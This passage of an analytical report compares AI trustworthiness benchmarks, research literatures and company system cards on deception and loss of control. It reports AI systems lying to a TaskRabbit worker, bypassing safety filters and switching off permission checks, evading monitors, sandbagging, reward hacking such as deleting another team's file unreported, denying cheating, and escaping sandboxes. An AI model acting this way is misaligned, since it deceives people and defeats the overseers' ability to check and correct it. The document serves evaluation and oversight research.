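The researchers acknowledge that they applied other labels loosely too. They count a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a hallucination, although the model may just lack the information. Most of the 9,502 questions labelled as testing the handling of several kinds of data contain only text, such as a description of a diagram.

Their figure for loss of control is also generous. They assigned 844 questions to this risk, or 0.4% of the collection, by adding up seven categories. But 813 of those questions came under misalignment, and most of these test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams. Like DecodingTrust's test of machine ethics, they don't measure how the model behaves.

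### What the zeros show

Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would remain even with a fairly large number of labelling errors, but this isn't certain for every category. The kappa scores measure agreement across all the labels together, so they can't show how well the judge recognises something rare or absent in the sample. For example, MMLU includes an exam on machine learning, and a judge that counts a described diagram as an image might well have counted some of the exam's questions under AI research.

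The zero for evading oversight is more secure, mainly because of the kind of questions in the collection. A model answering a multiple-choice history question has no overseer to mislead and no record to falsify. Anyone familiar with the six benchmarks could have predicted this result without a judge. The study is still useful because it shows in numbers that a company could report good results on all six without testing for loss of control.

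The study supports a narrower conclusion than some of its language suggests. Prandi and colleagues write that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, but their collection contains no benchmark designed to detect them. Their survey of company documents had found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, but they left those tests out of the collection. That helps explain why they found only 17 questions on CBRN weapons. Including MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures, among other things, how much power an agent gains, would have raised the count for power-seeking well above 15.

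The collection also has no trustworthiness benchmarks. DecodingTrust and TrustLLM would have added questions on bias, privacy and misuse, but probably none on evading oversight, since neither tests whether a model accepts correction. TrustGen, which has a dimension for advanced AI risk, might have narrowed this gap slightly. The gap therefore extends beyond the six chosen benchmarks, at least among the large public suites of 2023 and 2024.

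The researchers knew that companies also commission confidential tests from outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but replied that these tests are not part of a standard, public system of accountability. That is a fair complaint about transparency, though companies do publish some of their work on dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for instance, records that companies describe how they adjusted computing power in their hacking and CBRN evaluations. The code doesn't require public benchmarks, so a company can comply by other means if its methods are good enough to convince the AI Office.

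## What researchers published under the heading of trust

TrustNLP is a yearly workshop on trustworthy natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It published 144 papers between 2021 and 2026, and in August 2026 its organisers sorted them all by topic. Papers on truthfulness had multiplied since 2023, and papers on safety and on the inner workings of models had jumped in 2026. The organisers took their categories from TrustLLM and DecodingTrust and added one of their own, but they had none for deception or human oversight, so readers can't tell from the counts whether work on those two subjects grew.

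### How the organisers sorted the papers

Nearly all of the thirteen people who wrote *From Interpretability to Control* have also edited the workshop's proceedings. The paper starts with the six dimensions that TrustLLM tests and uses DecodingTrust to decide what belongs in each. It counts toxicity as part of fairness, and merges safety with machine ethics on the grounds that their methods are closely intertwined. It also adds explainability, which neither benchmark tests, because it had dominated the workshop's first two years.

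One of them labelled every paper from its title and abstract. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did the same under the same instructions. A paper could get several labels or none. All three agreed completely on 87 papers, or 60%. The human then reviewed the rest, able to see the models' suggestions, and chose the final labels.

Before this review, Cohen's kappa between the human and each model was 0.88 for privacy but 0.53 for machine ethics and 0.51 for safety, the two lowest of the six. The organisers also report that the models matched the human on more than 90% of individual decisions. But most labels don't apply to most papers, so a labeller who never assigned any would have matched about 82% of the final decisions.

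The low agreement on machine ethics and safety matters because work on controlling AI systems most naturally belongs there. The instructions define the category as alignment with human values, safety guardrails, harmful content and moral reasoning. The human put a data set of Korean legal questions in it, but put the paper "Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese" under robustness.

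### Six years of counts

| Dimension | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 | 38 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 30 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 29 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 27 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
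| **Papers published** | **8** | **8** | **28** | **21** | **38** | **41** | **144** |

Truthfulness, which covers invented facts and misplaced confidence, went from nothing to 13 or 14 papers a year. Explainability fell and then recovered, but with different methods. In 2021 researchers mostly asked which words in a text had influenced a model's decision. In 2026 they read a model's internal activations, or changed them to see what happened. Machine ethics and safety rose from 0 to 9. (Elsewhere in the paper, the organisers give 11 papers on explainability and 8 on machine ethics and safety for 2026.)

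The workshop grew fivefold, so shares are sometimes more informative than counts. The organisers call fairness the most consistent theme, but its share fell from 31% of papers in the first two years to 15% in 2026. The share on machine ethics and safety rose from 8% in 2025 to 22% in 2026. It had been 25% in 2022, but that was only two papers out of eight.

### Where papers on deception and oversight went

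Two papers from 2026 have "deceptive" in their titles. One uses language models to study deceptive reviews. The other, "Coercion Suppression Increases Preference Hallucinations via a Deceptive Bypass in K-Level Negotiation Agents", is about AI agents that negotiate. The human filed it under truthfulness, Nova chose truthfulness together with machine ethics and safety, and Claude found no category that fitted. In the table, the negotiation paper counts the same as a paper on software that adds false details to a summary.

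The human gave *ChatbotManip* (2025), which has "oversight" in its title, two labels, "truthfulness" and "machine ethics and safety". Contro, Deol and colleagues generated conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user on subjects such as consumer and personal advice. They told the chatbot to use manipulation tactics, to persuade the user, or simply to help. These conversations could help people build a filter that flags manipulation, but the chatbot manipulates because someone told it to, as with DecodingTrust's hostile prompts.

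"Hair-Trigger Alignment" is the paper most relevant to a model that behaves well only under test. According to *From Interpretability to Control*, it proves that a model can pass every black-box safety test, in which testers see only its outputs, and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking training update. The human filed it under robustness, so even the safety row omits it, although the organisers discuss it in their text as an example of the year's work on safety.

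Other work that could support oversight appears under explainability. One team built probes that track which concepts a model represents as it runs, which might one day reveal that a model represents its own report as false. Another team found that probes that seemed to distinguish kinds of reasoning had instead learned to recognise the format of the task. The truth probes that Qian and colleagues trained could fail in the same way, so they would need a similar check. The organisers conclude from such papers that tests of outputs miss hidden behaviour, and that evaluations should also examine models' internals.

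The organisers could have avoided the gap in the categories, since they were willing to add one for explainability. But they added it because the workshop had published so many papers on the subject. Under that rule, a neglected subject gets no row of its own, however important it is. The abstracts are public, so another team could relabel them with categories for deception and oversight.

### New abilities or old lists

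The organisers think researchers' attention followed what models could do, with a delay of some months. Chatbots became popular in late 2022, and the 2023 workshop had six papers each on truthfulness, robustness and privacy. It had published only one paper on any of these subjects in the previous two years. Better models, including open ones, then led researchers to study conflicts between dimensions of trustworthiness, such as fairness and explainability. After agents arrived, researchers turned to safety and the internal workings of models.

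The alternative explanation, that researchers studied what the lists named, is unlikely for 2023, because TrustLLM came out only in January 2024 and DecodingTrust has no dimension for truthfulness. Explainability reached 13 papers in 2026, although neither benchmark scores it. Privacy is on the EU's list, NIST's list and both benchmarks, but the workshop published only two papers on it in its last three years.

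The workshop's announcements fit the organisers' account. For 2025, TrustNLP's *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* gave privacy breaches, bias, copyright violation and adversarial manipulation as examples of risks. The 2026 call for papers, posted by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), opens with agents that write code, search the web and carry out research.

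Publications on trust or ethics in language models and generative AI surged after ChatGPT appeared. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* counted 3 in 2019 and 1,434 in 2024. Publications on almost any aspect of language models would have risen in those years, so the increase is weaker evidence of interest in trust specifically than it looks.

The organisers' explanation is also hard to refute. Companies released important models every year, so one can match nearly any change of topic to a release, and the organisers admit that they identified the pattern in retrospect. They attribute the return of explainability partly to new methods, which are a separate cause from model releases. A list might also influence researchers too slowly for the effect to appear in these counts. Someone with a new remedy for invented facts can report a score on an existing test, but someone studying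 deception may have to build the test first.

To check whether the workshop was typical, the organisers had Claude label 2,169 papers from four larger conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP). The mix of topics was close to the workshop's, so the workshop's call for papers probably didn't produce the pattern. However, the comparison uses the same six categories and includes only papers whose titles contain at least one of 30 keywords. The organisers name 14 of these keywords, including "hallucination" and "jailbreak" but neither "deception" nor "oversight". *ChatbotManip*'s title would not match any of the 14.

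### Trustworthiness at the ethics conferences

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, the two main conferences on AI ethics. The review selected the 43 papers that define, measure or model trustworthiness from the 241 published between 2018 and 2025 that contain the word. It recorded which properties each paper mentions, using the ISO vocabulary, the source of several NIST definitions.

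That vocabulary includes controllability, so the reviewers could count it here. Controllability appears in 5 of the 43 papers and safety in 3, compared with 21 for transparency and 12 each for accountability and explainability. Mehrotra and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to study a system's trustworthiness without its safety. Their numbers don't measure how much the two conferences publish on control overall, because the reviewers excluded purely theoretical papers and any paper that doesn't use the word "trustworthiness".

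The reviewers' main complaint is that researchers treat trustworthiness as a property of software and neglect the society around it. Few papers examine institutions such as the regulators, company boards and markets that reward or punish a careless developer. Few discuss who has the power to set the criteria or whose harms count. People affected by a system seldom help decide what would make it trustworthy. A rural clinic might want a diagnostic program that works without an internet connection, while a large hospital might care more about compatibility with its existing software. A developer who consults only the hospital could easily build something the clinic can't use.

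In 32 of the 43 papers, the values that researchers aimed for did not translate directly into results. One study of automated loan decisions was meant to help people judge whether a decision was fair, but it measured how well explanations worked in a controlled experiment. An explanation that satisfies a volunteer may not be enough for someone who wants to contest a loan refusal.

The reviewers also found that researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness. Some asked users how much they trusted a system, or observed how often they followed its advice, and presented this as evidence about the system. Only 9 of the 43 papers explicitly verified or validated their results, mostly with surveys.

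Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that companies will correct such misplaced confidence, since a seller has little reason to tell customers its product is mediocre. They recommend that developers justify the properties and measures they choose, and that affected communities help set the criteria.

### How far ethics and safety researchers engage with each other

Control may be rare in such papers partly because the people who study it mostly publish elsewhere. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 AI ethics papers from AIES and FAccT with 1,780 AI safety papers gathered from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to check each paper for references to the other field. It found none in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

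Most of the references the model found were brief. The model also scored how seriously each paper discusses the other field and how far the paper combines the two fields' ideas. Only 163 papers, or about 5%, scored high on at least one of the two scales. Of these, 72 combine ideas from both fields without discussing the other side's positions much, 59 do both, and 32 mostly reject the other field's views. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side. Some argue, for example, that worries about loss of control depend on AI systems having abilities they often lack.

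These scores are approximate. Two researchers who checked a sample agreed with the model only moderately at first, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the higher kappas are not an independent check.

The two fields share some problems, including flawed benchmarks, models that nobody can explain and weak governance. But the safety papers are almost alone in discussing collusion between AI systems, or models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Questions about how people can challenge an automated decision appear almost only in the ethics papers. A list of concerns drawn from only one of these literatures will probably miss several from the other.

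Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers together. They chose co-authorship over citations because a citation is an imperfect sign that one researcher has absorbed another's ideas. From twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 they selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and used keywords to label each one as safety, ethics or mixed. They then labelled the authors according to their papers, and calculated how many collaborations stay within one field:

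*share within a field = (safety–safety pairs + ethics–ethics pairs) / (those pairs + safety–ethics pairs)*

The result was 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller also report that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people, because 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the fields pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from how researchers collaborate in general, rather than from the split between safety and ethics.

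The 83.1% figure also exaggerates the separation. Two people who write a paper together both inherit its label, which makes them look more alike. More importantly, the published percentages are consistent with each other only if the calculation leaves out everyone with mixed work, who make up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network. Many researchers have therefore published work that touches on both fields, even though those who stay in one seldom write with those who stay in the other.

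## What AI companies test and report

A system card is a report in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. About seven of those pages cover political bias, social bias and election integrity, and 49 cover whether the model misleads people, evades monitoring or otherwise acts against its developers' intentions. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it examined bias at some length but did not test whether the model would deceive its users or developers. The lists of trustworthy properties in policy documents changed much less in those six years, so they can't explain most of the change in what companies test.

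### What would count as influence

A company can describe its existing work as "trustworthy AI" without changing its plans. If a list did influence a company, the list should have come before the work, the company should refer to it, and the work should follow its categories. Even all three together don't prove influence, since the company may have had its own reasons for testing the same things. A bank's lawyers, for example, would worry about bias in lending software even if no list mentioned it. The evidence is stronger when a company takes up a subject it had ignored, soon after that subject appears on a list.

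### Toolkits and early model reports

IBM looks at first like a clear case of influence. It released separate free toolkits for fairness, explainability and robustness, qualities that all appear in some form on the EU's list, and one of its employees, Francesca Rossi, was in the European expert group. A bank could use AI Fairness 360, which has more than 70 measures of fairness, to compare how often its software refuses loans to men and to women. It could use AI Explainability 360 to help show an applicant which facts counted against him, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to test whether slightly altered data would reverse the decision.

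However, IBM released the robustness toolkit in April 2018 and the fairness toolkit that September, before the expert group published its first draft in December. Only the explainability toolkit, released in August 2019, came after the guidelines. Researchers were already working on all three subjects, and Rossi and the other industry members could just as easily have brought their companies' categories to the group as adopted the group's.

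The early reports on language models are an even weaker case. OpenAI's GPT-3 report discussed misuse, energy use, and bias by gender, race and religion. In 2022 Google tested its PaLM model for toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, which DecodingTrust later used, and for stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. In 2023 Meta tested Llama 2 for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, using a public data set for each. Training the largest version to chat raised its score on TruthfulQA from 50% to 64% and cut its rate of toxic output on another test from 25% to almost nothing. Of these three subjects, only bias has its own heading in the EU guidelines. The simplest explanation for Meta's choice is that researchers had already published data sets for all three.

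Leading AI developers also reported few tests in common, which may mean they were not following a common list. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, checked which responsible-AI benchmarks five of them had reported. Three had reported TruthfulQA, at most two had reported each of the others, and one had reported none.

### Dangerous capabilities and safety frameworks

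Researchers in AI safety instead asked what abilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and then tested for them. Early in 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, test GPT-4 before its release. The center's testers checked whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help, and found that it couldn't. In one exercise, however, GPT-4 asked a worker on the online platform TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. The testing team later became METR.

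In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing models for nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, hacking and spreading to other computers. They also wanted separate tests of whether a model tends to use such capabilities to cause harm. Two years later, the EU's code of practice made the same distinction between capabilities and propensities and named several of the same capabilities.

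Companies built these ideas into safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and had updated it to version 3.1 by April 2026.

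Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, tests whether a model has reached them, and plans countermeasures in advance. Anthropic uses similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its September model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released the general version with safeguards that block some requests about biology.

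Trustworthiness benchmarks have no such step. A low fairness score on TrustLLM may embarrass a developer, but it doesn't commit them to anything. But the company that writes a safety framework also decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next Claude model, Mowshowitz (2026) considers most of Anthropic's decisions good but calls them "a function of vibes". According to *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic card, version 3.0 of the RSP (February 2026) puts less emphasis on thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. This leaves even more to the company's judgement.

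The frameworks first covered weapons, hacking and autonomy, and were slower to address deception. OpenAI's April 2025 revision set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, but listed deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards only as subjects for further research. Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive models in February 2025 and extended it that September to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, which is almost exactly how the EU's code defines loss of control.

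Some developers have gone further, using risk categories that are not headings on either the EU's 2019 list or NIST's 2023 list. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) sorts all severe risks into two categories, malicious use and loss of control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that assesses several models, uses five: hacking, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication.

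The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven developers had reported by July of that year. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic had described more than ten evaluations in detail, including a trial that measured how much its model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Google DeepMind had reported in moderate detail, and DeepSeek had reported nothing.

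Counts of company research are harder to find. The think tank IAPS collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. It found few or no papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting, or on models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. IAPS included only work on large-scale misuse and accidents, so its count can't show whether these companies published more on control than on fairness.

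### The headings of three developers' cards

The table sorts the main parts of three developers' reports by whether they resemble items on a trustworthiness list or come from a safety framework and the research behind it. It uses Anthropic's September card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September. For Google DeepMind, it uses the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) from February and the separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models.

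| Report | Part | What it covers | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | RSP evaluations (31 pages) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, alignment risk | Safety framework |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cyber (14 pages) | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and safeguards against misuse | Safety framework |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Safeguards and harmlessness (18 pages) | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias | Trustworthiness list |
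| Claude Fable 5.1 | Agentic safety (13 pages) | Criminal use of agents, influence campaigns, hijacking by hidden instructions | Both |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Alignment assessment (49 pages) | Misleading users, honesty, cheating, evading safeguards | Safety research |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Model welfare (27 pages) | The model's apparent preferences and distress | Neither |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Capabilities (40 pages) | Coding, science, professional work | Neither |
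| GPT-6 Astra | Internal deployment | Controls on the model inside OpenAI | Safety framework |
| GPT-6 Astra | Model safety | Harmful requests, users under 18, images | Trustworthiness list |
| GPT-6 Astra | Robustness | Jailbreaks, hijacking by hidden instructions | Trustworthiness list |
| GPT-6 Astra | Alignment | Staying within authorised limits, gaming oversight | Safety research |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card | Known limitations, mitigations, safety performance | Mostly trustworthiness list |
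| Gemini 3 Pro | Framework report | CBRN weapons and other severe risks | Safety framework |

In Anthropic's card, 94 of the 192 pages in these chapters belong to the safety framework or safety research, and 18 clearly belong to a trustworthiness list. The count is rough, and a chapter can be long because its results are hard to interpret rather than because the company put more work into it. Anthropic also discusses factual hallucinations under alignment, whereas TrustLLM would put them under truthfulness, but moving those few pages would hardly change the overall balance.

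Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The section numbers in Mowshowitz's review show that its card has the same main chapters up to the alignment assessment. The alignment chapter now has sections on impossible tasks, escapes from test environments, and whether the model tries to protect its goals from further training. Of the review's 37 headings, 19 concern this chapter and none concerns social bias, partly because Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new.

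Google separates the two vocabularies more than the other companies do. In its progress report on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes the framework as a way to manage "more nascent risks", alongside filters and training that keep its models within its content policies. A hospital that reads only a Gemini model card may therefore miss most of what the company knows about severe risks.

### What the companies found

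Anthropic's monitoring caught the September model getting around safety filters during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, and the model was trying to finish its task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be 10,000 such cases in 100 million outputs.

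Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception and no deliberate underperformance in the model. The model was also among the best the company had tested at controlling what it writes while reasoning, and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, the failure to find deception is less reassuring, because the model may be able to evade the monitoring used to look for it.

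OpenAI reported a similar combination for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and the new model is less likely to include incriminating information there. It succeeded in underperforming in tests without being noticed when told to do so, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

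OpenAI also measures "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and then undermines the test. This resembles the insurance assistant that behaves well only for testers. However, OpenAI counts such reasoning only when the model writes it down. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

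Anthropic has tried to get around this problem by examining models' internal activity. In the card for Fable 5.2, it reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Fable 5.1's less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, had been 35%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual to make a good impression, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Customers need to know which, and by how much, before they can apply the audit's results to their own use of the model.

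### Cheating by agents

Most public information about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that sell them. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker combines the two vocabularies. Its five "general risks" (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias) resemble NIST's, while its four "catastrophic risks" (chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) resemble those in the EU code.

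In its loss of control category, Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets a good score without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

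| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Fable's 4.1% could reflect that pattern or occasional cheating in many scenarios, and a customer would need to know which. The large differences between models are more informative than the small ones. Google's models alone range from 8% to 63%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a model's score. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.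 It is an outside tester, but it also worked with OpenAI on robustness tests for the GPT-6 Astra card.

Cawley's (2026) title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives a reason to class something as minor as a deleted file as loss of control, alongside catastrophic risks. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

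An agent can cheat without deceiving anyone, though, if it admits to taking the shortcut. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at both cheating and deception in its tests of hacking skills. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* opens by asking whether people can trust a model to do what they intended. AISI is applying the word "trust" to a problem that the lists of trustworthy properties mostly left out. It also notes that cheating makes tests of ability unreliable, because a model that found the answer key may appear to have solved the task.

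METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which agents exceeded their instructions and deceived someone. In five of its cases, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion is less reassuring for later models, because Anthropic found agents running with their permission checks switched off.

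The best-known incident of 2026 was a case of cheating. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July to look for the answers to a security test, according to InternetUA. Morris's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* describes tests of models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI in which agents also left their intended boundaries and reached real systems. Testers sometimes switch off a model's normal safeguards to find out what it can do, which makes an escape more dangerous.

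### Other reasons for companies' priorities

The Hugging Face incident explains some of OpenAI's recent work better than any policy list does. It meets the same three conditions, since it came first, OpenAI cites it as the reason for new controls, and the controls address what went wrong. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, added monitors that alert staff who can stop a task, and now requires models to pass alignment tests before its own employees may use them widely. Anthropic reacted to disclosures about how models had behaved in security tests by raising its estimate of the catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low".

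The law also meets the conditions. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and brings in outside testers under it. Most of this work would probably have happened anyway, since the code borrowed many of its categories from company researchers. Harmful manipulation may be an exception. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, three months before the code made manipulation one of its four mandatory subjects. Google DeepMind then added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, and Anthropic had one by the following year. Google DeepMind had studied persuasion before, so the code may not have been the only reason. But this is the clearest sign of a list changing what companies test, and that list had legal force.

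Voluntary promises have had less effect. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose what its models can do and how it had assessed their risks. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. When the card appeared, an expert on AI governance criticised it as meagre. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that month, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". A bank that builds its chatbot on a cheaper model may therefore find very little published information about that model's safety.

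Complaints and lawsuits explain other parts of the cards. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and about a week later the company announced parental controls. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on users under 18, with tests on subjects including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. NIST had already listed "emotional entanglement" as a risk in 2024, but the lawsuit alone gave OpenAI enough reason to take the subject seriously. OpenAI also draws many of its test questions from difficult conversations that users had with its products, which ties its priorities to its customers' problems.

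As models gain new abilities, companies need new tests and old ones become useless. Attacks that hide instructions in web pages matter much more now that agents can act on those instructions. OpenAI has retired two of its older tests for these attacks because recent models nearly always pass. In its current test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.8% of attacks, up from 96.2% for the previous model.

Companies also keep testing some subjects because cheap, ready-made data sets exist for them. Anthropic still runs BBQ, one of the six benchmarks in the Bench-2-CoP study, alongside evaluations it had to build itself. A company can download BBQ, score it automatically and compare the results with those of older models. A new test of whether an agent stops when told to has none of these advantages.
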